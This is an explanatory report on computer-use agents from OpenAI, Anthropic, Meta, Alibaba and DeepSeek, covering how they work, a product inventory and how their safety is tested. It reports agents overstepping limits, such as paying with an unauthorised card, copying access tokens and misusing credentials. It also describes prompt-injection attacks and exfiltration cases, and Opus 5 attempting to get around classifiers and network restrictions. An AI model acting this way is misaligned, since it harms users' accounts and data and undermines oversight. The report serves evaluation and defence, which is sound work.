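# Computer-use agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and how they are safety-tested before wide release

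## How a computer-use agent works and what can go wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a graphical interface by reading the screen, then clicking, typing and scrolling. Programs usually exchange data through interfaces built for software, but a computer-use agent uses the same buttons, menus and forms as a person, so it can work with websites and applications whose owners never planned for automation. It is built around a large language model that accepts images as well as text, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

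OpenAI released an early agent of this kind, Operator, to a small group of users in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists grocery orders, reservations and event tickets among the errands it could run. (A system card is a developer's published report on the testing and safeguards of a model or product.)

For example, a user types, "Book the trip in Ana's latest email." Ana, a colleague, has written that she and the user are meeting a client in Lisbon on 12 and 13 May, and has included a link to a hotel. The agent has to open the email, find the dates, choose a flight, fill in the hotel's form, pay, and reply to Ana. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 office errands roughly like this one, in which the shortest route from email to confirmed booking and reply takes 10 to 12 steps across two applications.

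### One cycle, step by step

The model controls the computer only through a harness, the software that sends the model screen contents, runs its actions and enforces limits. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* likens the harness to the hands on the keyboard and mouse.

For the Lisbon trip, the harness first sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the inbox. The model returns a structured command, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the image and 742 from the top. The harness performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, which shows Ana's email. The model then picks its next action from a short list. OpenAI's built-in tool has nine actions: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait, and take a screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model returns ordinary text instead of an action, or the harness reaches a step or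 time limit.

A model can also return several actions at once. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, tells developers to run such a batch in order and stop at the first failure, because each action usually depends on the one before. A single batch could enter a card number and press "Pay" before anyone has looked at a new screen, so Anthropic advises developers who want human approval to check for it before each action.

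Besides screenshots, an agent can use a page's accessibility tree, an outline of its links, buttons and text fields that browsers keep and that screen-reading software for blind users relies on. A harness can number each element in this outline and pass it to the model, which can then ask for a click on element 2 instead of giving coordinates. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends this method where a page has a usable tree, because a button's number stays valid when the layout shifts. The model uses screenshots for anything the tree leaves out, such as a seat map drawn as one picture. OpenAI's guide describes another option, in which the model writes short scripts that control the browser.

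Small faults in this loop can cause booking errors. If the harness shrinks a screenshot before sending it, it must scale the model's coordinates back up, or the click lands on the wrong date. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take and assess a screenshot after every step.

### Where the agent runs

The same errand exposes different things depending on whose machine the agent is operating.

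The agent may run on a computer in the developer's cloud, usually inside a sandbox, which is an isolated environment (such as a virtual machine) that limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one such sandbox, a container on Anthropic's servers where its chatbot runs code. The container lasts for one session and has no access to the user's files. An agent running this way starts without access to a mailbox or an airline account. For it to book the Lisbon trip, the user has to log in on the remote machine or hand over a password. The risk is roughly limited to the accounts and data the user has brought in.

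An agent in the user's own browser starts out logged in to the user's mail, airline, bank and employer's travel portal. This saves the user a lot of typing, but it also lets a mistake on the hotel's page, or a trick planted there, affect accounts unrelated to the Lisbon trip. When a task requires a logged-in session, Anthropic advises using a dedicated account with few privileges and having a human confirm any change to the account.

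The third place is the user's own desktop. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, Claude can open apps, control the screen and work on the machine "the way you would". This gives it access to local files and stored credentials. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a request to read a file of cloud passwords and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attack used typed text and did not involve the screen, but the same risk applies to any agent on a desktop. Because the user had entered the instruction, there was nothing anomalous for a filter to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

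A virtual machine on the user's own computer is a compromise between these arrangements. Anthropic built Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, this way. Code that Claude runs can access a folder the user has chosen, while the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the folder could still get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because the sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers and checked only the destination. OpenAI tells developers who build their own setup to keep personal files and credentials out of the sandbox and to open the network only to the sites the task requires. For the trip, those would be the mail service, the airline and the hotel.

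### Four kinds of harm

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by whether the user, the model or the website might be at fault. Anthropic similarly divides risks into misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attack. Model misbehaviour covers two problems with different remedies: the agent may get the task wrong, or it may overstep its permission to get the task done. Separating these gives four kinds of risk.

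**Misuse.** The user asks for something harmful, such as booking the Lisbon trip with a card number stolen from someone else's mail. The agent should refuse, because the request is harmful even if the agent carries it out without error. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on phones with real commercial apps in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* and found that they readily carried out requests for fraud and harassment.

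A **prompt injection** is an instruction hidden in content the agent reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes. In Anthropic's example, a supplier's email contains an instruction in white text, invisible to the user, to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The hotel's page or an advertisement on it could contain the same instruction.

This is hard to prevent because the agent must take dates from Ana's email without following instructions in it, and both reach the model as text in the same input. OpenAI tells developers that only the user's direct instructions count as permission, however urgent the text on the screen. But this user has asked the agent to act on an email. If the email includes "and send the hotel our passport scans", that line could be part of the trip plans or an intruder's addition. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent should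 ask the user before sending anything.

An agent can make **mistakes** that cause harm even when nobody intends it. For example, it might book a nonrefundable fare for 12 June when the date in the email is 12 May. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts resembling everyday use and counted 13 errors. Eight were easy to undo. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder on the wrong date. That rate is for a model from early 2025, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) still gives a wrong recipient as a standard example, alongside transfers to the wrong account and files deleted as a side effect.

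Some mistakes happen because the agent fails to connect two facts. In one of the SEAM errands, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. The session's page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and her client record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming on its own, and no attacker is involved.

**Overreach.** Suppose an agent is booking a flight and the airline declines the user's card. The browser also has a company card saved, so the agent pays with that and reports that the trip is booked. The user wanted the booking but never allowed the agent to use the company card. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call this behaviour overeagerness, which they define as surprising or reckless action beyond what a reasonable user would expect, in pursuit of the user's own goal. *Overeager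 Coding Agents* (2026) treats it as a problem of authorization rather than capability, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer the boundary.

Most documented cases involve agents that write code. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only to keep the job running. They also tested coding agents in a setup where the agent's own credential fails and a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.

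An attack and overreach can look the same to an observer, for instance when files are sent where they should not go. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes them by cause, calling a case an attack if an attacker steered the agent and overreach if the agent read its task too broadly and exported more than it needed.

### Why a chatbot's safety results do not carry over

Safety tests for chatbots mostly examine what a model writes, especially whether it refuses dangerous requests. In a harness, the same model's output is carried out as actions using the user's logins. It can spend money or send messages that can't be recalled, and at every step it reads text that strangers may have written. Operator scored 100% on OpenAI's standard test of disallowed content, but that kind of test could not have caught the misdated medication reminder.

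A model that recognises a harm in conversation may still carry it out as an agent. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared text and actions in six leading models and found cases where a model refused a harmful request in words but attempted the forbidden action anyway. This happened 219 times even under standing instructions that stressed safety. Zhou and colleagues showed models the pages of harmful bookings and asked whether to proceed. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the tasks. When the same models acted as agents on the same pages, they completed 18–51% of the bookings, and more than four-fifths of the completed bookings were ones they had flagged when asked.

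One partial explanation, suggested by *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), is that a model's safety training acts mainly when it first reads the task, and that the model seldom reconsiders after starting. Splitting a task into subtasks makes this worse. The paper examines 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently refused when working alone but consistently failed to refuse when it did the clicking for a larger system that gave it one subtask at a time.

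The gap varies between models. In SEAM, the Anthropic and OpenAI models made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of the five configurations did so partly because they left work undone, finishing only 24–66% of the harmless versions of the same errands. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at its lowest reasoning setting, made the harmful booking in 3.6% of runs and still finished 84% of the harmless errands. So a model can apply its judgement to its actions, and finding out whether it does requires testing those actions.

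*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues, more radically, that limits on an agent must sit outside the model. Its reasoning is that refusal suits harms in the text itself, but an agent does harm when the authority it uses does not match the authority its user granted, and what the user granted may appear nowhere in what the model reads. In the company card example, nothing on the airline's payment page shows whether the user may spend the employer's money. The good results in SEAM do not rebut this argument, because the decisive facts in those tests were on the screen.

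### Safeguards and red teaming

Safeguards are protections that a developer adds around the model. Four recur across products:

- A confirmation pauses the agent before a consequential step, such as paying for the flight, until the user approves.
- Supervision on sensitive sites requires the user to watch; on email services, for example, Operator stopped whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
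- Classifiers are separate models that scan what the agent reads and flag likely prompt injections.
- Sandboxing restricts the files, accounts and websites within the agent's reach, whatever the model tries to do.

Computer-use agents rely heavily on asking users to confirm actions, which works only if users read the requests. OpenAI advises developers to ask immediately before a risky action and to explain the action and its risk. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Participants without a software background each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7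 of which went beyond the assigned task. In the group that had written their own permission rules, 148 of these excess actions went through in total, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

Developers look for such weaknesses by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. For Operator, OpenAI's own staff first tested a model without safeguards. OpenAI then added a first set of protections and invited outside testers from twenty countries to get around them. Because the agent was working on the live internet, OpenAI asked these testers to avoid tasks that could do real damage, and some built mock websites and emails for their attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that the findings might therefore miss the worst real-world cases.

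## Which products exist and how widely each has been released

Whether a developer tested an agent before wide release depends on what counts as the agent and which day counts as its release. Both were fairly clear for Operator, a separate website with a single function. Its successors are released in stages and change models every few weeks, and many of them are one function inside a larger app.

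### What counts as a product

In the inventory below, a computer-use agent product is a model and a harness that a developer supplies together, so that people outside the company can have the agent operate a graphical interface without writing software. Four borderline cases show what this definition includes and excludes.

This inventory excludes coding agents that work only in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. They can do serious damage, as the exercise with Claude Code and the file of cloud passwords showed, but they don't operate a screen. Coding agents tend to gain that ability later, though. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both started with code and files and can now control a desktop. The inventory therefore selects products by what they can do, and it includes Claude Code only for its desktop control.

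Models that can operate screens but are sold only through a programming interface are also excluded. One example is Anthropic's computer-use tool, available to developers since October 2024. Customers must build or adapt the harness themselves, so any product that results is theirs. The table still lists the tool because it was Anthropic's first release of the ability that its later agents use.

Open weights (model parameters that anyone can download and run) published with demonstration code are the hardest releases to classify. The code serves as a rough harness, and a competent programmer can get it running with the model in an afternoon. But the developer runs no service and sets no limits, and each user has to assemble the agent. The table therefore lists these releases as open weights, not as products. Leaving them out would hide much of Alibaba's contribution.

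The most common case is an assistant that acts through app connections. OpenAI's workspace agents, for example, carry out a team's routine work across its software tools. They became generally available on 22 May 2026, according to the company's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*. For the Lisbon trip, an assistant of this type could answer Ana through the mail service's programming interface without opening a window. An assistant that has only connections is outside the definition, but many products can also control the screen, and the inventory includes those. Claude, for example, looks for a connection to the service first and takes over the screen only where it finds none, according to Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*.

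This distinction is getting harder to draw. Since 31 August 2026, the browser built into OpenAI's desktop app has been able to use tools that websites offer to AI agents, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. An agent using these tools has the page open but doesn't click its buttons.

### What counts as wide release

A product is widely released when the general public, or all paying customers, can use it in a main market, whatever the developer calls the release. A main market is a large region where the developer does much of its business. For an American company, the United States alone is enough.

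ChatGPT's paid plans range from the cheap Go to a $500-a-month version of Pro. Here, an agent counts as available to "all paying customers" if a person can get it by buying the developer's standard individual subscription, which is ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro. Launches limited to more expensive plans or a waitlist don't count. Availability on Go is not required. If it were, some of OpenAI's wide-release dates would be later, and one agent, dots, would not count as widely released at all.

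Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has three possible release dates. Anthropic began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, opened the extension to every paid plan as a beta in December 2025, and declared it generally available in 2026. Under the definition of wide release, the date is December 2025 despite the beta label, because from then on any American with a payment card could have Claude operate a logged-in browser. The new test results that Anthropic published with the 2026 announcement therefore came before general availability but months after wide release.

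A launch in one country can also be a wide release. Meta opened its agent, Muse, to American adults in September 2026 and to other countries over the next three months. For Muse, testing before wide release therefore means testing before the September launch. The later launches are still worth recording because they bring in new users, new languages and websites that the agent may never have been tried on.

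A product's underlying models can change after its release. OpenAI launched its agent ChatGPT Work in July 2026 on GPT-5.6. By the end of October it had added GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and it advertised better computer use for several of them. The product's release date is still July, but a test of GPT-5.6 is not evidence of how GPT-6.1 Terra handles a booking form. Each new model is in effect a new wide release of the part that makes the decisions, so each needs its own check for whether it was tested beforehand.

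When ChatGPT Work came out, its browser on the web and on phones could not log in to sites. OpenAI added this ability for Plus and Pro subscribers on 25 August, nearly seven weeks later. They can now have the agent fill in passport renewal forms or look up the price of an X-ray in an insurer's portal. This change expanded what the agent's mistakes could affect more than most model upgrades do.

Open weights are widely available from the day they are published. A developer can switch off a hosted agent, as OpenAI did with Operator, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Any testing meant to inform the decision to release them therefore has to be finished before the upload.

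### The inventory in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each have at least one product in wide release. DeepSeek has none of its own. The table lists no desktop or workplace agent from Alibaba, but one may exist because the Alibaba entry is current only to early 2026.

| Product | What it operates | Where it runs | Who can use it | First release | Current stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | Websites | Browser in OpenAI's cloud | ChatGPT Pro subscribers, until its retirement | January 2025 | Retired; never in wide release under its own name |
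| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Websites and files | Virtual computer in OpenAI's cloud | Pro, Plus and Team; later Enterprise and Edu | 17 July 2025 | Wide release 17 July 2025; newer products have overtaken it |
| Atlas, agent mode (OpenAI) | Websites | The user's own Mac | Paying subscribers | October 2025 | Wide release October 2025; retirement announced July 2026 |
| Computer Use in Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app (OpenAI) | Desktop apps and browser | The user's own Mac or Windows computer | All plans, including Free | April 2026 | Wide release by 9 July 2026 |
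| ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | Websites; on desktop also local apps | OpenAI's cloud, or the user's computer | Paid plans on web and phone; all plans on desktop | 9 July 2026 | Wide release 9 July 2026 |
| Dots (OpenAI) | A cloud computer; the user's laptop with permission | Mainly OpenAI's cloud | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise | 29 September 2026 | Wide release 2 December 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Websites | The user's own Chrome browser | All paid plans | August 2025 | Wide release December 2025; generally available since 2026 |
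| Desktop control in Cowork and Claude Code (Anthropic) | Desktop apps | The user's own computer, at first only Macs | Pro and Max | 23 March 2026 | Wide release 23 March 2026, as a research preview |
| Muse (Meta) | Websites | Virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Adults in the US, Canada, the UK and the EU; free tier | 8 September 2026 | Wide release 8 September 2026 |
| *Not products by the definition:* | | | | | |
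| Computer-use tool (Anthropic) | Whatever the customer connects | The customer's harness | Developers | October 2024 | On sale through the programming interface |
| GUI-Owl (Alibaba) | Phones and desktops | Any suitable machine | Anyone | August 2025 | Open weights; cannot be recalled |
| Harness (DeepSeek) | Code and files; screens only through other people's plugins | The user's own computer | Anyone | 13 August 2026 | Developer preview |

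### OpenAI

OpenAI has released more of these products than any of the other four companies, and it quickly retired or sidelined the early ones. Operator ran a browser on OpenAI's servers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, then a $200-a-month plan, ever had access to it.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI put Operator's browser into ChatGPT agent, which could also research a question and edit spreadsheets. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), Pro, Plus and Team users got it that day, and Enterprise and Edu customers got it on 8 August. Because Plus was included from the start, the July launch was the first wide release of an OpenAI computer-use agent. OpenAI has since added a notice to the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), calling it outdated and pointing readers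 to newer agent products.

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser for the Mac with ChatGPT built in. Its agent mode could click and type in the user's own browser, including on sites where the user was logged in. OpenAI called the mode a preview, but Plus subscribers had it from the first day, which makes it a wide release. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would begin retiring Atlas, with August as the planned date, and it moved the same abilities into a Chrome extension and a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app.

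OpenAI first offered control of the whole desktop through its tool for programmers, Codex, in April 2026. By June, the Windows version let users set separate access rules for each application, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*. On 9 July, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app and made Chat, Work and Codex available there on every plan, including Free. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes the app's Computer Use function as clicking, typing and moving files across the user's applications in the background. At that point, more than 5 million people were using Codex every week, over a million of them for work outside software development. OpenAI did not report how many Codex users let it control the screen.

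Desktop control was therefore widely released by 9 July 2026 at the latest, and possibly earlier, since Codex already had many paying users in April.

ChatGPT Work launched the same day. It is an agent for longer jobs, such as turning customer research into a campaign brief, and can work for hours. It does much of its work through app connections but also has a browser. On the web and on phones, OpenAI released it first to Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers and promised Plus and Business access within days. The desktop release was not staged. Users can also include Computer Use in a scheduled task, so the agent may be operating applications when nobody is at the keyboard.

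OpenAI then extended the product platform by platform. A Linux preview released on 14 August could control a browser but no other desktop applications. At the end of August the browser extension, until then limited to Chrome, began to work in Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. These small steps meant that ChatGPT Work could operate a good deal more software in December than in July.

Dots are the newest of OpenAI's agents and the clearest example of a staged launch. A dot stays on between conversations, so a user can ask it to watch the household's internet bill and look for a better deal when the price goes up. OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026 for adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, but Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Companies on the Enterprise plan got a beta that an administrator had to turn on.

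In November, OpenAI let selected Plus subscribers try dots (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). It released them widely on 2 December, when it opened them to Plus subscribers everywhere, lifted the European exclusion, and switched them on by default for Enterprise (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). In the nine weeks before that, a smaller group was already using dots, whereas earlier products such as ChatGPT agent had no such period under their own names.

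OpenAI's dots appear to be computer-use agents. They reach more than 4,000 applications through plugins, which alone would make them only assistants with app connections. But each dot also has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud, which the owner can open and watch, and with permission it can work directly on the owner's laptop, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. It is a fairly safe inference that dots use the screen, since it would be odd to give them a computer that people can watch if they never did.

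The table omits two other groups of OpenAI agents. At the September launch, OpenAI previewed specialist agents that an employer sets up with their own credentials for one job, such as processing invoices, and offered them only through pilots. In November 2026 it introduced healthcare agents, but it is unclear whether these operate a screen or work only through connections to clinical software.

### Anthropic

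Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic sold computer use to developers first, in October 2024, and later built agents around it for ordinary customers.

Claude in Chrome was the first of those. It acts through whatever accounts the browser is already logged in to. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents it as a way to reach software that has no connection to Claude, such as internal dashboards and suppliers' portals. Since general availability, Claude can act without the user approving every step, so the extension asks for fewer approvals than the version paying customers got in December 2025. It still does not run on phones or in other browsers built on the same code as Chrome.

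Cowork launched as a research preview in January 2026 and at first worked mainly on files. Both Cowork and Claude Code gained desktop control on 23 March, according to Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes*. Pro and Max subscribers on Macs could turn it on, and they could also give Claude tasks by messaging it from a phone.

Anthropic also called this a research preview, but Pro is its standard individual subscription, so desktop control was in wide release from the day it appeared. The preview label doesn't limit how many people are exposed, though it gives some reason not to count this as a wide release, since users who see it will expect faults and some will keep the agent away from their bank accounts.

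In April, Anthropic moved Cowork from preview to general availability for all paid subscribers on macOS and Windows. 9to5Mac listed the six features that came with the change, including group spending limits and finer access controls. Desktop control was not among them, so Cowork's general release does not by itself show that Anthropic considered desktop control finished.

Claude Duet, which Anthropic announced on 21 October 2026, is an app for professionals and small business owners that watches their connected services, sends a short brief each morning, and carries out tasks while they are away. It is unclear whether it counts as a computer-use agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes work across connected apps and credits the company's research on browser agents for part of Duet's defences, which suggests that Duet may use a browser but does not confirm it. Duet has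 not yet been widely released and is open only by waitlist, starting with Pro and Max subscribers in the United States.

### Meta and the question of Manus

Muse is Meta's only computer-use agent in the inventory. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it works on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, using a browser that they can watch. It can fill out forms and book travel, and Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse can also negotiate on a person's behalf.

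Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 to people aged 18 and over, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse has a free tier, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the great majority of users should be able to stay on the free tier (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse is therefore available to the general public, while OpenAI's dots still require a subscription.

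The other countries followed within three months. Muse reached Canada before the EU (Vegvari, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*). It came to the UK on 24 November with support for local shops and travel services (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*). Meta announced the EU launch on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026). By then people had downloaded the app millions of times, according to a Reuters figure cited in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026).

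Meta also bought Manus, a platform whose agent browses the web and writes reports, for about $2 billion on 29 December 2025. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in China that later moved to Singapore, had released it in March 2025. Beijing later blocked the acquisition on national security grounds, and by August 2026 Meta was preparing to undo it completely, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus told some of its users to back up their work because it would delete anything they had produced since the day of the purchase.

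In early September, Manus was operating independently again under its founders. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) calls the acquisition "proposed", but the deletion of data back to 29 December fits a completed purchase that then had to be reversed. The company's long-term ownership is still undecided. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make the Chinese internet company Tencent its largest shareholder.

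Based on this record, Manus no longer belongs to Meta, so its desktop agent is not among Meta's products for December 2026, although it would have been that spring.

### Alibaba

Alibaba has released its screen-operating agents mostly as research that others can download. In January 2024, its researchers and university collaborators published Mobile-Agent, a system that operates phone apps by tapping and swiping. The first version had no model of its own and relied on OpenAI's GPT-4V to read the screen. In August 2025, the same project released GUI-Owl, a family of open-weight models trained to operate phones and desktop computers. Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL, released in January 2025, can also operate both.

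Anyone with suitable hardware can combine these models with the project's code to get a working agent. Under the rule for open weights, GUI-Owl has been in wide release since its publication, though surely far fewer people run it than use ChatGPT.

Alibaba's Qwen app, its answer to ChatGPT, is a consumer agent with a very large potential audience, but what Alibaba had released by early 2026 falls outside the definition of a computer-use agent. In January 2026 Alibaba connected the app to its own shopping, payment, travel and map services, so that users in China could order a meal or book a trip inside the chat. Because Alibaba owns both the app and these services, it can connect them directly and doesn't need an agent that finds and clicks buttons on Taobao, its shopping site.

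### DeepSeek

DeepSeek sells access to its models and publishes their weights. In August 2026 it also released DeepSeek Harness, software for turning a model into an agent. DeepSeek labels it a developer preview and has published the source code.

As shipped, Harness works on code and files. DeepSeek describes a standard mode with the full set of tools and a minimal mode with only a command line and a file editor, and it names no tool for controlling a screen. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, an entry in an index of coding agents, lists abilities such as editing code, running terminal commands and scheduling tasks, but not screen control. This is consistent with a May report by Yicai Global (2026) that DeepSeek was said to be assembling a team to compete with Claude Code. On 29 September, DeepSeek added a desktop app that gives Harness its own window, but this does not mean that Harness can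 operate other windows.

Everything in Harness is a plugin, however, and outsiders can write them. One gives the model control of the user's live desktop on macOS, Windows or Linux. Glama's *@valkia/dsh-plugin-computer-use*, which documents the plugin, states that users have to opt in and that the function is "not a default Host capability". The plugin began as code contributed to DeepSeek's project and is now in a separate repository. Tabbit's *DeepSeek Harness browser plugin* describes another, from the company behind the Tabbit browser, that lets Harness work in a browser already signed in to the user's accounts.

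A user who installs either one has a computer-use agent. The user can choose a DeepSeek model to run it, but Harness also accepts models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Even with a DeepSeek model, the agent is not DeepSeek's product under the definition, because DeepSeek did not supply the part that operates the screen.

In early November, DeepSeek reported 1.54 million daily users of Harness on its own service and about 35,000 third-party plugins. About 60% of active users had built or installed at least one plugin. These figures do not show how many of the plugins control a screen. If even a small share of users had one that does, thousands of people would be running an agent that no single developer put together, and it is hard to say who should have tested it.

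## What a safety evaluation of an agent measures

Developers publish three kinds of safety material about agents: results from testing a model alone, results from testing the model inside its product, and descriptions of safeguards without test results. One document often contains all three, though each supports a different conclusion.

### Tests of a model, tests of a product, and lists of safeguards

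Researchers test a model alone by connecting it to their own harness and mock websites. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, did this in a public competition to hijack 13 models. For the computer-use scenarios, they built simple booking sites and approval dashboards and reached the models through the developers' programming interfaces. Such a test measures how a model responds to an attack, but not whether a product's classifier would have caught the attack first or a confirmation request would have stopped a payment.

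A product test runs the attack through the harness, standing instructions and safeguards that customers get. The results can be better or worse than those of the model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat site, which adds safety instructions, than through the bare programming interface. But *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of 300 tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% as part of a multi-agent system.

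A document's title doesn't show whether its tests cover a model alone or a model with safeguards. The Opus 5 card is about a model, but its tests include safeguards unless otherwise noted.

A statement such as "the agent asks before it buys anything" describes a design, but not how often the agent really asks or how often users approve a bad purchase. Even a test of one safeguard by itself may not show how the agent will behave. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models whether web pages contained a prompt injection and, separately, had the same models carry out tasks on those pages. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the separate check. Detectors also raise false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged roughly one clean page in five, and an agent that stopped that often would be close to unusable, so a useful report on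 a detector gives its false alarms as well as its misses.

### Which test detects which harm

Misuse, prompt injection, mistakes and overreach each need a different test, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Harm | Test that would detect it | What counts as failure | How a poor test misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harmful requests from the user, with harmless look-alikes for comparison | The agent carries out the harmful request | The agent fails for lack of skill and the tester records a refusal |
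| Prompt injection | A harmless task, with instructions planted in a page, email or file | The agent does what the attacker wants | The attacks are old, or the agent never opens the page |
| Mistakes | Harmless tasks with no attacker, some with a hazard in plain view | A wrong date or recipient, or a harm the agent could have foreseen | The tester checks only whether the agent finished |
| Overreach | A harmless task with an obstacle and an unauthorised way around it | The agent uses access the user never granted | The test offers no tempting shortcut |

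*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* measures both how often an agent proceeds without refusing and how often harm results, to distinguish agents that won't do a harmful task from those that can't. The open-weight agents in its tests never refused. One of them, OpenCUA-72B, did less harm than a smaller model from the same family on two kinds of task, but the paper attributes this to the model hallucinating steps it had not taken rather than to caution.

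The paper calls its harm figure an attack success rate, although every user instruction in it is harmless. In 141 of the 300 tasks, the harm comes from carrying out the request itself, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. The 73.0% it reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't be compared with an attack success rate for prompt injection.

Overreach may be too rare for a small test to find. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions, combined with some rarer violations, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test with 100 runs would find nothing 99% of the time. Developers therefore need to monitor real use as well as run tests, though monitoring can only find problems after some people have the agent.

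### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal divided by the number of attacks counted. Testers have to decide how to count both.

The success rate in the competition depends heavily on the denominator. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit only the attempts they wanted judged. Across 41 scenarios, eight of them involving computer use, they made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report rates per attempt, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model was hijacked at least once, so a test that recorded only whether each model could be hijacked would give a rate of 100%.

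Many testers instead count by scenario, and record a failure if any attempt in it succeeds. This method usually gives a higher rate when each scenario has several attempts. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* uses this method with three runs per task.

**Fixed and adaptive attacks.** Testers can use fixed attacks, which are the same for every agent, or adaptive attacks, which they change in response to an agent's defences. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the two on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that worked through software tools rather than a screen. The strongest attack in an existing public test succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the test's tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, according to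 CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

Chen and colleagues automated this process. Their system starts with an injection, usually one found on a real website, and runs the agent on a page that contains it. If the attack fails, one model diagnoses the failure, another rewrites the injection, and the system tries again, up to 64 times in all. The original injections succeeded on 0.5–4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. With rewriting, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for five other models. Part of this increase comes from the extra tries, since each original injection got only one.

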